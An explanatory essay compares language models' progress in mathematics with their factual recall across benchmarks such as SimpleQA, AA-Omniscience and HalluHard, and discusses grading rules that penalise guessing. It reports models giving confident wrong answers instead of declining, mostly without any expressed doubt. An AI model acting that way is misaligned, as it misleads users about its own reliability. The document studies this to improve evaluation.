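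If a perfect test-taker were marked wrong on every flawed question, it would score 93.5%. By that standard, the early version of o1, at 92.3%, had almost no room to improve. Mathematics led by 0.42 in log-odds at the end of 2024, but rescaling o1's score so that 93.5% counts as full marks raises it to 98.7%, which would put language ahead by 1.44. This overcorrects, because a model can still give the expected answer to some flawed questions and MATH also has errors, but it puts mathematics' small lead in doubt.

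Harder tests of knowledge followed, though none is a pure test of language. Top scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science test, are close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6%, a difference of about three questions. Scores are lower on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built after MMLU became too easy. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 set a record of 53% in June 2026 despite refusing 9% of the questions. Many of the exam's questions are mathematical, so a higher score may not mean a model knows more facts.

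### Right, wrong and "I don't know"

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). It includes only questions that at least one of four OpenAI models got wrong, so scores are much lower than they would be on the questions people usually ask.

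A grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. When asked which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, a model is correct if it names Wout Weghorst and incorrect if it adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. Testers can give one point for a right answer, give zero for declining and subtract p points for a wrong answer, and the choice of p changes the ranking. The last two columns give points per 100 questions.

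| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points, p = 1 | Points, p = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | −5.4 | −390 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | −22.6 | −509 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 36.1% | 35.0% | −7.2 | −296 |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but scored lower under either penalty because it almost never declined to answer. When the penalty p is 9, a model needs to correctly answer 90% of the questions it attempts in order to score at least zero.

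SimpleQA had faults of its own, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, removed duplicates, corrected answers and cut the set to 1,000 questions. They tested these models without web search:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | −28.2 |
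| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | −50.5 |
| o3 | 51.6% | 47.7% | 0.7% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 2.9 |

OpenAI's models improved slowly, and GPT-5 still got more than four in ten questions wrong. The table slightly exaggerates the improvement since GPT-4o, because Haas and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o and two other models had missed. Models with search answered nearly all the questions correctly.

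### Better at math, worse on facts

o4-mini had the highest average on MathArena's math tests in May 2025, but it answered fewer SimpleQA Verified questions correctly than GPT-4o, which was much weaker at math. o4-mini was a small model, and small models store fewer facts.

Model size doesn't explain why o3 gave more false answers than o1. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 answered 33% of the questions falsely in PersonQA, its internal test of facts about people, compared with 16% for o1. Yet o3 had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath when OpenAI announced it in December 2024, against a previous best of 2%. It also answered more PersonQA questions correctly than o1, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false, which means that it declined fewer questions.

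Results from later models show that training can reverse this. On SimpleQA without browsing, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, while the small reasoning version of GPT-5 got 22% right and only 26% wrong, according to Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*. The newer model made fewer errors because it declined to answer about half of the questions.

The results since then show no steady trend. Many come from AA-Omniscience, a test of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The test subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The testers also report a hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, rather than declined, among those it did not answer correctly. A high rate means the model seldom declines to answer when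 it doesn't know.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 answered 57% correctly the following April. Their hallucination rates, the share of the remaining questions they answered wrongly instead of declining to answer, were nearly the same, at 88% and 86%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore gave wrong answers to about 41% of all questions (0.88 × 47%), and GPT-5.5 to about 37%. Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato* concludes that leading models are only getting more confident in their mistakes, but the hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly.

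Some models are much more cautious. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, and xAI's Grok 4.20 set a record low of 22% in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, although it was well behind the leaders in general ability. Anthropic's larger models then became less cautious. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported in July that Claude Opus 5 scored seven points higher on the test than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose 14 points to 50%. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5, and that its net score was slightly lower.

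OpenAI reports a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra on an internal test, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are hard to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI changed them to 2% and 9.4% on launch day and later changed them back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the company had not disclosed the number of test questions.

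OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports substantially fewer errors in conversations where users had flagged earlier models' answers as false. This comparison favors a new model because the test consists of cases in which earlier models failed, so a model that made just as many errors overall, but in different places, would still score better.

### Why rare facts are hard to learn

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. The same model repeatedly miscounted the Ds in DEEPSEEK, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one. More reasoning can fix the counting error because the answer follows from the question, but it cannot supply a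 birthday the model doesn't know.

Their mathematical result concerns models that have had only their initial training. Suppose the training data contain N statements of arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, and a share s of these statements are about facts that occur only once. The share of facts seen once is a standard estimate of how often a new question will be about a fact not seen at all. With at least 99% probability, the model's error rate is then at least

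s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The number of possible wrong answers is w, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training data. For birthdays, w is 364. If s is 20%, N is a billion and δ is zero, the model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. This result holds even if the data has no errors.

Practice improves factual recall less readily than math because learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model recall anyone else's, while solving one equation helps it solve others. Grading isn't the obstacle, since a program can check a birthday as easily as a sum. Practice on factual questions can still teach a model when to decline to answer.

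### The dispute over grading

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after further training because developers optimize them for tests that reward guessing. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, which included MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

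They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns one point, declining earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model with probability q of being right expects

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is greater than t. At a threshold of 50%, a model that is 60% sure should answer, since it expects 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. At 90% the penalty is nine points, so it expects −3 and should decline. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate hallucination test if guessing still wins everywhere else.

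*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees about grading and adds a second incentive. People who rate answers often prefer confident ones, so reward models trained on their ratings encourage confidence. But the paper argues that some hallucination is unavoidable, whereas Kalai and colleagues say this is true only of models fresh from initial training. They point out that a system with a question-answer database and a calculator could say "I don't know" to anything those can't answer, and so never hallucinate. Both claims can be right, since such a system would be of little use for open-ended writing.

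The main practical objection to stricter grading is that it could make models less useful. Claude Opus 4 gave few wrong answers on SimpleQA Verified, but it declined nearly two thirds of the questions, and many users would prefer a model that attempted more of them. Explicit confidence thresholds partly meet this objection because they let the same model answer more readily in a quiz than on a medical question.

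Other evidence suggests that grading is only part of the problem. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) asked 16 models the same factual questions, first alone and then as part of a longer request. Models that gave a date correctly when asked directly could get it wrong in the longer answer, and one error made another more likely. Neither the rarity of a fact nor a reward for guessing explains why a model would get it wrong only in the longer answer.

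Longer answers also limit how much search helps. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a February 2026 test with follow-up questions on law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without search and 30% with it. On the research questions, search cut the rate of bad references from 38.6% to 7%, but in 29.5% of cases the model still made claims that its sources did not support.

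Users can't rely on a model's tone to spot these errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Answers with one were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for answers without one, so expressed doubt was a real but weak sign of error.

### The latest models side by side

OpenAI's September 2026 results allow a comparison across companies. The table uses FrontierMath Tier 4 for mathematics. Each gap is the other benchmark's score minus the math score, in points, with log-odds in parentheses. Models could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam.

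| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | Gap, GPQA | Gap, Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 96.0% | 57.2% | −1.6 (−0.53) | −40.4 (−3.42) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 93.7% | 65.0% | 5.9 (0.73) | −22.8 (−1.35) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 93.7% | 63.6% | 20.5 (1.69) | −9.6 (−0.45) |

Whether the models score higher in mathematics or language depends on the test. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 score lower in mathematics than on GPQA but higher than on Humanity's Last Exam. Comparing the models on the same test is more informative. GPT-6 Astra has by far the highest math score of the three but the lowest score on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers a range of academic subjects. The math scores are less exact than they look. They are consistent with a test of only 41 problems, and Forlini found that OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 moved between 78%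 and 87.8% in the days around the launch.

AA-Omniscience measures whether a model can recall ordinary facts and admit when it can't, which GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam do not. GPT-5.5 offers the clearest recent comparison of this ability with math. It scored 40 points lower on AA-Omniscience (57%) than on the AIME (97%), a gap of −3.19 in log-odds. In 2020, GPT-3 scored 38.7 points higher on MMLU than on MATH. The gap has since reversed, although the tests are different and AA-Omniscience is much harder than MMLU.

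Models look better on facts when compared with people. A person checking SimpleQA's answer key scored 94.4% with web access, and the leading models of 2025 were nearly perfect on SimpleQA Verified when they could search. GPT-5 answered half of such questions from memory, which few people could do, but most people would know which ones they couldn't answer.
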